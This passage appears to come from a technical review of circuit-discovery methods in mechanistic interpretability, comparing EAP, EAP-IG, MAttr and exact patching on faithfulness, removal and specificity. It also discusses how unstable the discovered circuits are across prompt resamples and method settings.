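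However, an average of 5.6 means the circuits often exceed the full model by a wide margin. In October, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared MAttr's released circuits with those from the paper's own method on a version of the benchmark that scores whole components. The average distance from the full model was about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for the paper's method.

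They also tested rankings of attention heads, the units that move information between words, on five tasks in each of three models. The removal score measures how much performance falls without the circuit, and specificity subtracts the damage to other tasks. All three scores give extra weight to small circuits:

| Method | Faithfulness | Removal | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
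| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Here EAP-IG did worse than plain EAP on every measure when both ranked heads by signed scores. When they ranked by absolute size, EAP-IG was slightly better on faithfulness and removal but still worse on specificity. Averaging gradients along a path therefore does not always improve the ranking, but it can help a great deal. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of a circuit for tracking which properties belong to which objects rose from 0.25 with EAP to 0.80 with EAP-IG.

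The same paper shows that high faithfulness can be misleading, because a circuit can be faithful even when the data mixes tasks that have different circuits. When the researchers searched for a single circuit on an equal mix of two tasks, they sometimes found one that was faithful on both, even though the circuit for one task failed on the other.

Circuits can also change with the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, randomly resampled the prompts for each task 100 times and searched for a circuit with each resample. On average, two circuits shared only 56 per cent of the connections found in at least one of them. Part of this variation is real, because even exact effects differ from prompt to prompt, but the gradient approximation adds more.

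The results also depend on the method's settings. In one model, changing how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts and what it used as replacement values produced two circuits that overlapped by less than 9 per cent. Their error rates were nearly identical, at 19 and 20 per cent, so a faithfulness test could not have shown which one the model used. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap across resamples and tentatively suggest 80 per cent as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes how researchers often use attribution scores to narrow down the candidates, then confirm the important ones by intervening on the model directly.
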